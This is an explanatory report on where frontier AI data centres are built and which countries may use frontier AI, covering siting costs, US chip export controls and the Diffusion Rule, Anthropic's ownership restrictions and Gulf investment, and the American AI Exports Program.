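# Where AI data centres are built and which countries may use frontier AI

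## What is being decided, and by whom

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on specialised chips, which they gather by the hundred thousand in large data centres. The chips' processing power is called compute, and only a few countries have much of it. Companies decide which countries to build the largest data centres in and which countries can use the best models, and governments permit, forbid or steer both choices. Both must balance the aim of letting many countries share in what AI can do against the security risks of theft of the technology, military use by a rival, attacks on data centres and dependence on the states that host them.

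A large new AI data centre can need a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of one site of about that size, OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion. A company building in northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for a grid connection, whereas officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can tell state-owned utilities to serve an AI project first. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 months in the United States, though the US figure assumes a friendly state such as Texas. Building in the UAE is therefore only slightly faster than building at the best American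 sites, but years faster than building at congested ones.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt site worth about $10 billion over its life would cost $543 million. They did not model a gigawatt site, but if the loss grows in proportion, each year in the queue costs the company more than $5 billion. That is a strong reason to go abroad, but the company can't make that decision alone. The US government has to license the chips, and the Emirati government has to supply the power and will want something in return.

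### Four things a country can receive

"Access to AI" can mean chips, a domestic data centre, a model's weights, or use of a model over the internet. These differ greatly in what the recipient gets and in how the supplier can later reverse its decision.

A country that buys chips can run any model it can get hold of, including models the seller dislikes. The seller can't recall the chips, but it can refuse to sell the next generation. Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a refusal does little harm at first and serious harm later. Chips can also end up in other countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 is small enough to smuggle, while some larger AI processors are much harder to steal.

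A data centre brings the host country construction work, tax revenue and, most importantly, jurisdiction over the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that once an operator has invested, the host government can require it to take local partners and keep data in the country, and can inspect the site. These powers do not give the host control of the models. A foreign company that owns the machines can withdraw its staff, software and models, though it would leave a very costly building behind. That potential loss gives the host some leverage, which Brookings warns host states could use against the United States in a diplomatic dispute.

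Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy and enough chips can run the model, and no supplier can take the copy back. The supplier can only withhold later models, which matters because an old model soon falls behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, introduced a control on the weights of certain closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "Diffusion Rule". The rule was never enforced, and BIS has since removed the weights category.

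Access over the internet costs the recipient the least but also leaves it owning the least. A hospital in Nairobi can start using a frontier model tomorrow without any AI chips in Kenya. But the supplier keeps the model and can immediately cut off a person, a company or a country. The supplier's government can also force it to do so, as the US did in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter required a licence for any foreign person to use two Anthropic models.

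A supplier worried about misuse will prefer to sell AI it can switch off, but a customer worried about being cut off will prefer to get the chips and model weights.

### Training, inference and the speed of light

Training creates a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips that constantly exchange data, so companies have mostly kept each training run on one site. Epoch AI notes that links between distant sites add points of failure. Customers aren't waiting for answers during training, so the site can be built wherever there is power. But it will hold the new model's weights and much of the company's research, which makes it a valuable target for spies.

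Inference splits up easily, since one user's request need not share a building with another's. Brookings adds that inference is sensitive to latency, the delay before data arrives, and that companies gain from siting it near users. For chatbots the gain is small, as a short sum shows. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. For a user 12,000 kilometres from the data centre:

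12,000 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 60 milliseconds each way, or 120 milliseconds for the round trip.

Epoch AI estimates that a frontier model writes about 100 words a second, so an answer of 1,000 words takes around 10 seconds. The distance to the data centre adds 1.2% to that. Real cables take detours and the equipment along them adds delay, but even if these doubled the extra time, it would stay under 3%. An AI agent that worked for an hour and made a thousand round trips, one after the other, would lose two minutes. A nearby site does help with self-driving cars and AI-driven video games.

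For most text work, distance is a weak reason to build inference sites abroad. Brookings also mentions lower bandwidth costs as a reason. Law may matter more. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) describes how China, Russia and Türkiye require companies to store certain kinds of data within their borders, which pushes cloud companies to build there to serve those markets. The same requirement can backfire in a small market, because a cloud company may decide there are too few customers to justify a data centre.

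Nobody has good figures on how compute divides between training and inference. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has shifted decisively to inference, but also a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. The distinction is also hard to enforce, because the same data centre can do both and outsiders often can't tell who is using the chips or for what. A government that approves a large site "for inference" is relying on the operator's word unless it has some way to check.

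### What companies weigh

Where AI data centres can be built depends first on electricity. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the US, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Japan, France and Britain can host a few giant sites, but they would need a great deal of new generation to host an industry as large as America's.

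After power comes speed, and the time from approval to operation differs widely: Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 34 months for Britain, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. They also calculated how much value a 100-megawatt US site would lose from various misfortunes:

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
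| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Hot climate, so more cooling | $60 million |

Cheap land and labour barely affect the ranking, because chips and other computing equipment make up some 70 to 80% of the capital cost and their price is much the same everywhere. The ranking depends on assuming high revenue ($10 for an hour's use of one of Nvidia's GB200 units). The study acknowledges that if AI services became less profitable, a lost year would cost less and electricity prices would matter more. It also calls its conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary.

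Permits raise issues of both speed and local politics. Several US counties have moratoriums on new data centres, and Brookings reports bipartisan bills to impose them statewide.

The large cloud companies used to have little trouble financing data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. AI developers that depend on outside investors face more direct pressure to raise money. This helps explain the appeal of the Gulf, where state funds can invest in the same project that the state supplies with power.

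The host country's law and the physical safety of the site also matter. The law may let the host government demand data or order changes to operations. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. The Carnegie estimates above do not include the effects of that war. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues added a six-month delay, higher insurance costs and shipping disruption, the UAE's 3.5% advantage over the United States became a 1.7% disadvantage.

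### What governments can do

The government of a chip-exporting country has three main tools. It can require licences and attach conditions to them. It can make agreements with other governments, as President Trump did in May 2025 with the UAE and Saudi Arabia over large AI data centres. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the notice and public comment that usually accompany a general rule. The June 2026 order took this form.

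Host governments control permits, the grid and data laws. Companies can also refuse customers whom the law would let them serve. A user in a given country may therefore lack access to a model because Washington forbade it, because the user's own government did, or because the company chose not to offer it there.

### Where the compute is now

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an update of 27 October 2026, estimates from customs records that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, which added up chip clusters, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025. China's lower share in the newer estimate may reflect the change of method more than any real decline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the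 European Union's share below 5% in 2025 and found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

Some figures for China are much higher. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts China at 21% and the United States at 46%. Wu's figures cover all computing capacity, not just AI chips.

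Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location suggests. Epoch AI calculated that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the US, so a count by location would assign a Microsoft data centre in Sweden to Sweden, even though a US company owns it.

Such totals are usually given in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's stock at 17.1 million. That figure goes out of date quickly, because the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By late November 2026 the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, and the five largest were all in the United States. The biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus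 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that.

Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital expenditure from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion in 2026, and companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion.

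### How US export control works

American export rules matter far beyond America because Nvidia, Google and Amazon supply most of the world's AI compute. The rules also define an export broadly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, it includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States and the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a "deemed export"). A foreign engineer who reads controlled source code in a California office has therefore received an export. The definition of a "reexport", reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*, covers sending an item from one foreign country to another, so a Malaysian company that sends American AI chips on to China still needs permission from Washington.

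Rented computing power fits this scheme badly because no chip crosses a border when a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia over the internet. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses such remote access.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules require licences for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and the rules treat Macau the same way. Group D:4 includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

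The second test is where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If either is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the sale needs a licence, even if the chips go to an office in Singapore, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023. The bureau issued the guidance because exporters were unsure whether the test still applied after it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test still applied because it was older than that rule.

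The third test is how powerful the chip is. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from being rated lower when its maker quotes the slower speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Less powerful chips can also need a licence if they pack enough performance into a small area.

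The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule did not cover chips with slower links to other chips, so Nvidia designed one for China. A rule issued in October 2023 restricted those chips too. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, but in May the new administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A November 2026 rule tightened controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote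 Access* (2026) explains that this rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

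## The case for keeping computing power and models among allies

The Diffusion Rule is mostly gone, but the argument behind it still shapes American policy. Its supporters think the United States and its allies should keep most of the world's AI compute on their own territory and keep the best models away from rivals, at least while AI is improving quickly. In the industry, they include the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Phillips-Robins, who advised the Commerce Secretary while her department was writing the rule, makes a version of the case with colleagues at Carnegie. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress had already said that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors".

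### Why a lead in compute matters

The case rests on the premise that frontier AI brings military and political power. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on a 2024 assessment by the US intelligence community that AI models could serve advanced military and intelligence purposes, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI could also make autocrats more secure. Autocrats have needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and effective armies, which may become rival centres of power, and AI could do some of the work of both. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that governments will soon be able to use AI to "repress citizens at unprecedented scale".

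To slow a rival down, a government has to withhold something the rival can't easily replace. Researchers emigrate and data is easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that an exporter can count, and very few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the chips, and Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who quote researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing as saying "No chip, no AI," estimate that China's AI chip production was 1 to 4% of America's in 2025 and expect it to be 1 to 2% in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's.

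China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024 and could power every chip it can plausibly make. It is short of chips, so building more power stations would not make up for those that Washington withholds. American companies can get chips but wait years for power, which tempts them to install their chips wherever power is available.

A lead is worth more the faster the field moves. Take a country whose chip output runs 18 months behind America's. Epoch AI estimates that output doubles about every nine months, so the gap is two doublings and the country makes a quarter as much:

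(1/2)^(18 ÷ 9) = 1/4

If output doubled only every three years, the same 18 months would leave the country with 71% as much, and holding it back would hardly be worth a diplomatic quarrel. Anthropic hopes for a lead of about this length. In a paper quoted by the news site HODL FM, it writes that the US and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" if they act now against chip smuggling, the use of offshore data centres, and distillation (training one model on the answers of another). That range is the company's own projection, and a lead in model quality need not match a lead in chips.

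Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that a lead in AI tends to grow, because a developer with a better model wins more customers and can use both the revenue and the model to build the next one. They argue that democracies will be tempted to cut corners on safety in a tight race, whereas a clear lead leaves time for oversight. They write that "Democracies do not need a monopoly on AI", and they don't expect democracies to keep authoritarian states from powerful AI forever.

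Finally, a government that refuses a sale this year can approve it next year, but it has far fewer options once the chips are in a foreign warehouse, the data centre is built or someone has copied the weights. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil, because a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real damage by taking it offline. They also point out that the United States has spent heavily, under the CHIPS and Science Act, to bring chipmaking home from one geopolitical hotspot, and see no sense in sending the next critical technology to another. They would work with the Gulf states but not depend on them, because of the region's wars, its governments' close ties to Beijing and their interest in surveillance.

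The proposed alternative is a coalition of democracies. Its electricity supply looks good, since the United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone. But the allies have been slow to build data centres. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "Gigafactories" in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started building one. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December. Until the other allies build faster, most of the computing power kept among allies will be in the United States.

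### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had long barred customers in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept using its model, Claude, through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) formally extends the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

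Under this rule, a Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a company in Shenzhen can't use Claude, even if a holding company in Dubai sits between them. A firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder falls below the 50% threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it because that threshold is only one example of the control the rule bans. A Chinese engineer at a French bank is unaffected, since the test is who owns the bank. The US chip rules are similar, but they depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based and set no ownership percentage.

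Anthropic gives three reasons for keeping its models from companies under authoritarian control. Laws can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff object. They could build applications that serve a rival's military. They could also use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. The legal reason is the strongest because it applies even if nobody at the customer means harm. The distillation reason is partly commercial, since any company that sells access to its models wants to stop others from copying them.

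Anthropic presents the rule as part of a commitment to making AI "advance democratic interests". Amodei had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model early that year. But the rule doesn't sort customers by whether they live under a democracy. Anthropic sells to the Gulf monarchies and says that it excludes regions for "legal, regulatory, and security risks". In practice the line follows rivalry with the United States more closely than it follows forms of government. That is a defensible security policy, though it is narrower than the language about democracy suggests. (Enforcement is a separate problem, since customers can hide their owners.)

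### Taking Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. In July 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would now seek money from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* quotes the leaked message. Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying at the frontier without it would be substantially harder. He conceded that taking the money would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

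The memo distinguishes owning part of a company from controlling its supply chain. Amodei opposed large training sites in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use the chips for military dominance or for leverage over democracies. He argued that a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" would give them neither. He acknowledged that an investor who might fund the next round has "soft power", and that the largest sums might come only with conditions. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and then "hold firm if they ask".

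Amodei also had to explain why Anthropic, which had lobbied against Gulf data centres, was now asking Gulf states for money. He wrote that without a central authority to block such deals there was "a race to the bottom", and that Anthropic had lost the fight to prevent it. He saw no inconsistency in campaigning for a ban and then reluctantly doing the same as everyone else once the ban had failed. This is a fair account of a collective-action problem, since one company's abstention would not have kept Gulf money out of AI. But the same reasoning would equally excuse Anthropic for building data centres in the Gulf, because by Amodei's own account most of the other companies were by then content to run their largest training jobs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Anthropic holds back only because it judges data centres there to be a greater danger than Gulf shareholders.

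The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies, not their rivals, should decide the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Qatar's sovereign fund has since invested again, in a $65 billion round in 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) lists the Qatari fund and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI fund, among its backers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, and Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, both describe how well MGX did. The $20 billion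 gain Varghese reports implies that MGX's stake was at least 1.3% at the flotation price.

Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, calls this a double standard. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic warns of "authoritarian AI" without mentioning that an authoritarian monarchy owns part of the company. The omission is hard to defend. The charge that Abu Dhabi's stake undermines the policy is weaker, because a shareholder with 1 or 2% can't direct where Anthropic trains its models. The huge cluster Anthropic shares with Amazon is in Indiana. The flotation should also weaken the soft power that worried Amodei, because Anthropic can now sell shares to anyone. Still, outsiders can't see what a large investor asks for in private.

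Amodei called selling to the region "pure positive", as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy and built no data centres there. That view became harder to hold in September 2026, when Al-Monitor carried Anthropic's own report that people had used Claude for missile and influence projects in the UAE, Iran and Yemen. So far the company has kept to its principle on chips and data centre sites but has given way on accepting capital, where refusing would have cost it most.

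### The Diffusion Rule

The central authority that Amodei saw as missing had existed on paper for a few months under the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described it as a way to ensure that the best AI technology "stays out of the hands of our foreign adversaries". The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

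The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could import AI chips for use there without a licence, after signing a one-time certificate. At the bottom were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, where officials would presume to refuse. Every other country had a cap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials would normally approve exports to such a country until it had received 790 million TPP of chips over the years 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

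790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its country's cap from 50,000 to 100,000 advanced chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone now has almost 15 times the computing power that the higher cap would allow.

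The caps had deliberate exceptions. Any buyer outside the bottom tier could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A company from a capped country could also apply for approval as a trusted data centre operator if its government had an agreement with Washington. Once approved, its allowance in each country would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, and none of this counted towards the country's cap.

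Large operators from the top tier could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, in exchange for limits on where they put their chips. An American company with this status could place no more than 50% of its AI computing power outside the United States, no more than 25% outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. For a company with one million identical chips, that means:

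| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 partners together | at least 75% | 750,000 |
| All capped countries together | at most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one capped country | at most 7% | 70,000 |

To use its whole allowance of 250,000 chips, the company would have to spread them over at least four capped countries, because three could hold only 210,000. It could also expand abroad only if it added chips at home, and each extra chip in the UAE would require about 13 more elsewhere.

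The 7% limit mattered most for the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the Abilene site has about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and uses a little over 200 megawatts. At that ratio, 70,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, and a gigawatt site would hold around 500,000. To put that many in one capped country, a company would need more than seven million such chips in total. Google, which has roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, has the equivalent of about four million H100s, an older and weaker chip. A gigawatt site in the UAE was still possible, because several American companies could each have brought their 7% to a shared campus and a local operator could have added its own allowance, but no single American company could have depended on such a site for most of its computing power.

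The rule also barred approved operators from training a controlled frontier model outside the top tier without permission. They could fine-tune one, using up to 25% of the computation used in its original training. These limits did not apply to inference. For security, data centres had to meet the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and their server halls could have no windows.

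According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a separate control on model weights initially covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Officials would by default refuse licences for recipients based outside the top tier. The control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. The exemption is logical, since there's no point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that every strong open release would shrink the control, which would cover nothing if open models caught up with closed ones.

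### Why the rule failed

The law firm Clifford Chance wrote in February 2025 that the framework appeared to have bipartisan support. By May the new administration had dropped it amid protests from industry and US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster.

The list of countries explains much of the partners' anger. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were left out of that tier. Poland, Portugal and Greece had the same standing under the rule as countries that are not US allies.

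Companies had practical complaints. Selling advanced chips almost anywhere would need a licence or a formal exception. A cloud company would have to plan its sites around limits set as percentages of its total computing power, tell the government 180 days before shipping chips to a new location, and report twice a year on the chips in each facility. Nvidia's customers in capped countries would also have known in advance how much they could buy before Washington started refusing them, which gave them a good reason to look for another supplier early.

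Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Before that date, the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The siting shares therefore never bound anyone, but the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

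The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rescission removed several licence exceptions and the whole category for model weights. The bureau kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad with American technology. It also went back to requiring licences by country group and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. This approach is narrower than the Diffusion Rule because it targets places from which chips might leak instead of trying to ration compute worldwide.

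The end of the control on model weights is probably the greater loss for those who want restrictions. No supplier can recall weights once they have been copied, and US export law no longer has a specific category for them. Washington now has to act case by case to stop a particular model from leaving the country, as it did with its letter of June 2026.

### What the argument takes for granted

Restrictions work only if China can't get around them. If a company in Shenzhen buys chips through a middleman or rents them in a third country, China still gets the computing power, and the US government knows less about where it went.

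Keeping computing power and models among allies also works only if excluded countries can't get them elsewhere. For chips, that was still largely true in 2026. China's output was a few per cent of America's, so a country that couldn't buy from Nvidia would struggle to fill a large data centre with Huawei's processors. The assumption is much weaker for models, and the control on model weights reflected this by exempting everything up to the level of the best open-weight model. A country cut off from closed American models loses only the capability they have beyond the best model it can download. That extra capability may matter a great deal to a cyber-warfare unit but very little to a hospital. Limits on chips can therefore slow a rival's training, but limits on models do much less to restrict everyday use.

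The argument also fits some countries better than others. Its steps about military power and the value of a lead apply to China, not to an ally like Portugal. The case for capping chip exports to Portugal rests on the risk that chips will leak from there or that Portugal will exploit its position as a host. The Diffusion Rule also set security conditions to address those risks. People who trust inspections and audits will therefore think the caps added little except resentment, while others will want them as a second line of defence.

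Some critics point to the interests of the companies making this case. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, on a policy essay that calls for a coalition of the United States and its allies with tighter chip controls, advises readers to bear in mind Anthropic's own influence in the industry. Biddle argues that technology companies use the "race" with China to fight regulation, and points out that the United States already uses AI for surveillance and war. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors ran short of chips, but it also gives up customers under its ownership rule. Carnegie, which has no AI models to sell, reaches similar conclusions in its study.

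The restrictive view is hardest to defend on reversibility, because refusing to sell can be as permanent as selling. A country that Washington turns away may sign a long contract with another supplier or build an industry of its own, and it won't abandon either when Washington changes its policy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues share this worry, which is why they want a broad coalition rather than a closed one. If the United States doesn't lead one, they expect middle powers to make their own arrangements, with Beijing or with each other. France and the UAE are already pursuing a joint AI data centre worth more than $30 billion, with backing from MGX.

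## The case for building and selling widely among partner countries

Supporters of wide export start from the premise that a country that can't buy American AI will still want AI. It can wait, go through a middleman or accept a weaker Chinese system, and whichever supplier it ends up with will train its engineers and sell it the next upgrade. These supporters agree with the restrictive camp that AI matters for national power and that China is the main rival, but they disagree about how to treat other countries. They argue that if partner countries are going to build on somebody's technology, Washington should want it to be American and should sell to as many of them as it safely can.

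The Trump administration has made exporting American AI to allies official policy. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

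Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" when it came out. Jensen Huang, who recently stepped down as the company's chief executive, has argued that the United States should want the world to build on American technology just as it wants the world to use the dollar. OpenAI says it wants to help countries that prefer to build on "democratic AI rails". Both companies stand to earn a great deal if governments accept the argument.

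The influence would come mainly from the difficulty of switching away from American chips. Engineers write software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's programming tools, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and money. The revenue could also be large. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, could cost about $14.4 billion. If computing equipment makes up 70 to 80% of that, as in Carnegie's estimates for data centres generally, suppliers would receive $10 billion to $11.5 billion, with much of it going to Nvidia. Supporters also expect the United States to see more of how AI is used abroad. An American company that runs a foreign data centre knows who its customers are and can turn some of them away, whereas Washington would learn very little about the customers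 of a site run by Huawei.

Partners such as the Gulf states can also offer power, empty land and money at the same time, which American sites cannot. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and to help fund American data centres as powerful as the ones it gets at home. Most of the chips sent to the UAE could also stay under the control of American companies. Under a preliminary agreement that Chavez describes, up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year could go to the UAE, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would install 400,000 of them.

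### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's main tool is a programme to sell "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a country needs to run AI. The packages include hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Under the agency's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, a consortium of companies assembles each package. If the Commerce Department approves the package, American officials present it to foreign governments as a standing offer.

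In return, the companies get help including faster reviews of export licences and priority access to federal credit, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. Credit may matter more to many buyers, since a middle-income country can't pay for a data centre out of a sovereign fund as Abu Dhabi can.

The programme leaves open who owns or operates a site. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Export Promotion Is Aim of New DOC Program*, each proposal must name its target countries and describe a business and operating model. The executive order calls for that model to include a high-level description of who will build, own and run the data centres. A package could therefore leave an American cloud company in charge or hand the whole site to the buyer. The order also requires the sellers to comply with US export controls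 and rules on end users. The host's commitments depend on the chip licence and the contract, so they will vary from deal to deal.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export programme between April and June 2026, three times as many as the government had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In the same article David Fogel, a Commerce official, calls AI "a race America has to win". In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the programme had by then become "American SI Exports". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. From 30 November companies could also apply to meet a specific demand from a foreign market, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), by the Chinese financial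 news agency Cailian Press.

Many applications don't show that the programme works, because companies have reason to ask for cheap credit and a quick licence even for sales they were already planning. Salesforce, one of the companies selected, already sells business software around the world. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could become a way of approving deals "industry would pursue anyway". They want the government to use it as economic statecraft, which would mean spending public support where it changes a country's choice of supplier. Better evidence of success would be a country that was about to sign with a Chinese supplier but switched because of the American offer.

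### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a diplomatic initiative covering the AI supply chain, including semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. Japan and South Korea were among the early signatories, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. In August the department added a programme to speed up trade with allies in AI-related goods (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

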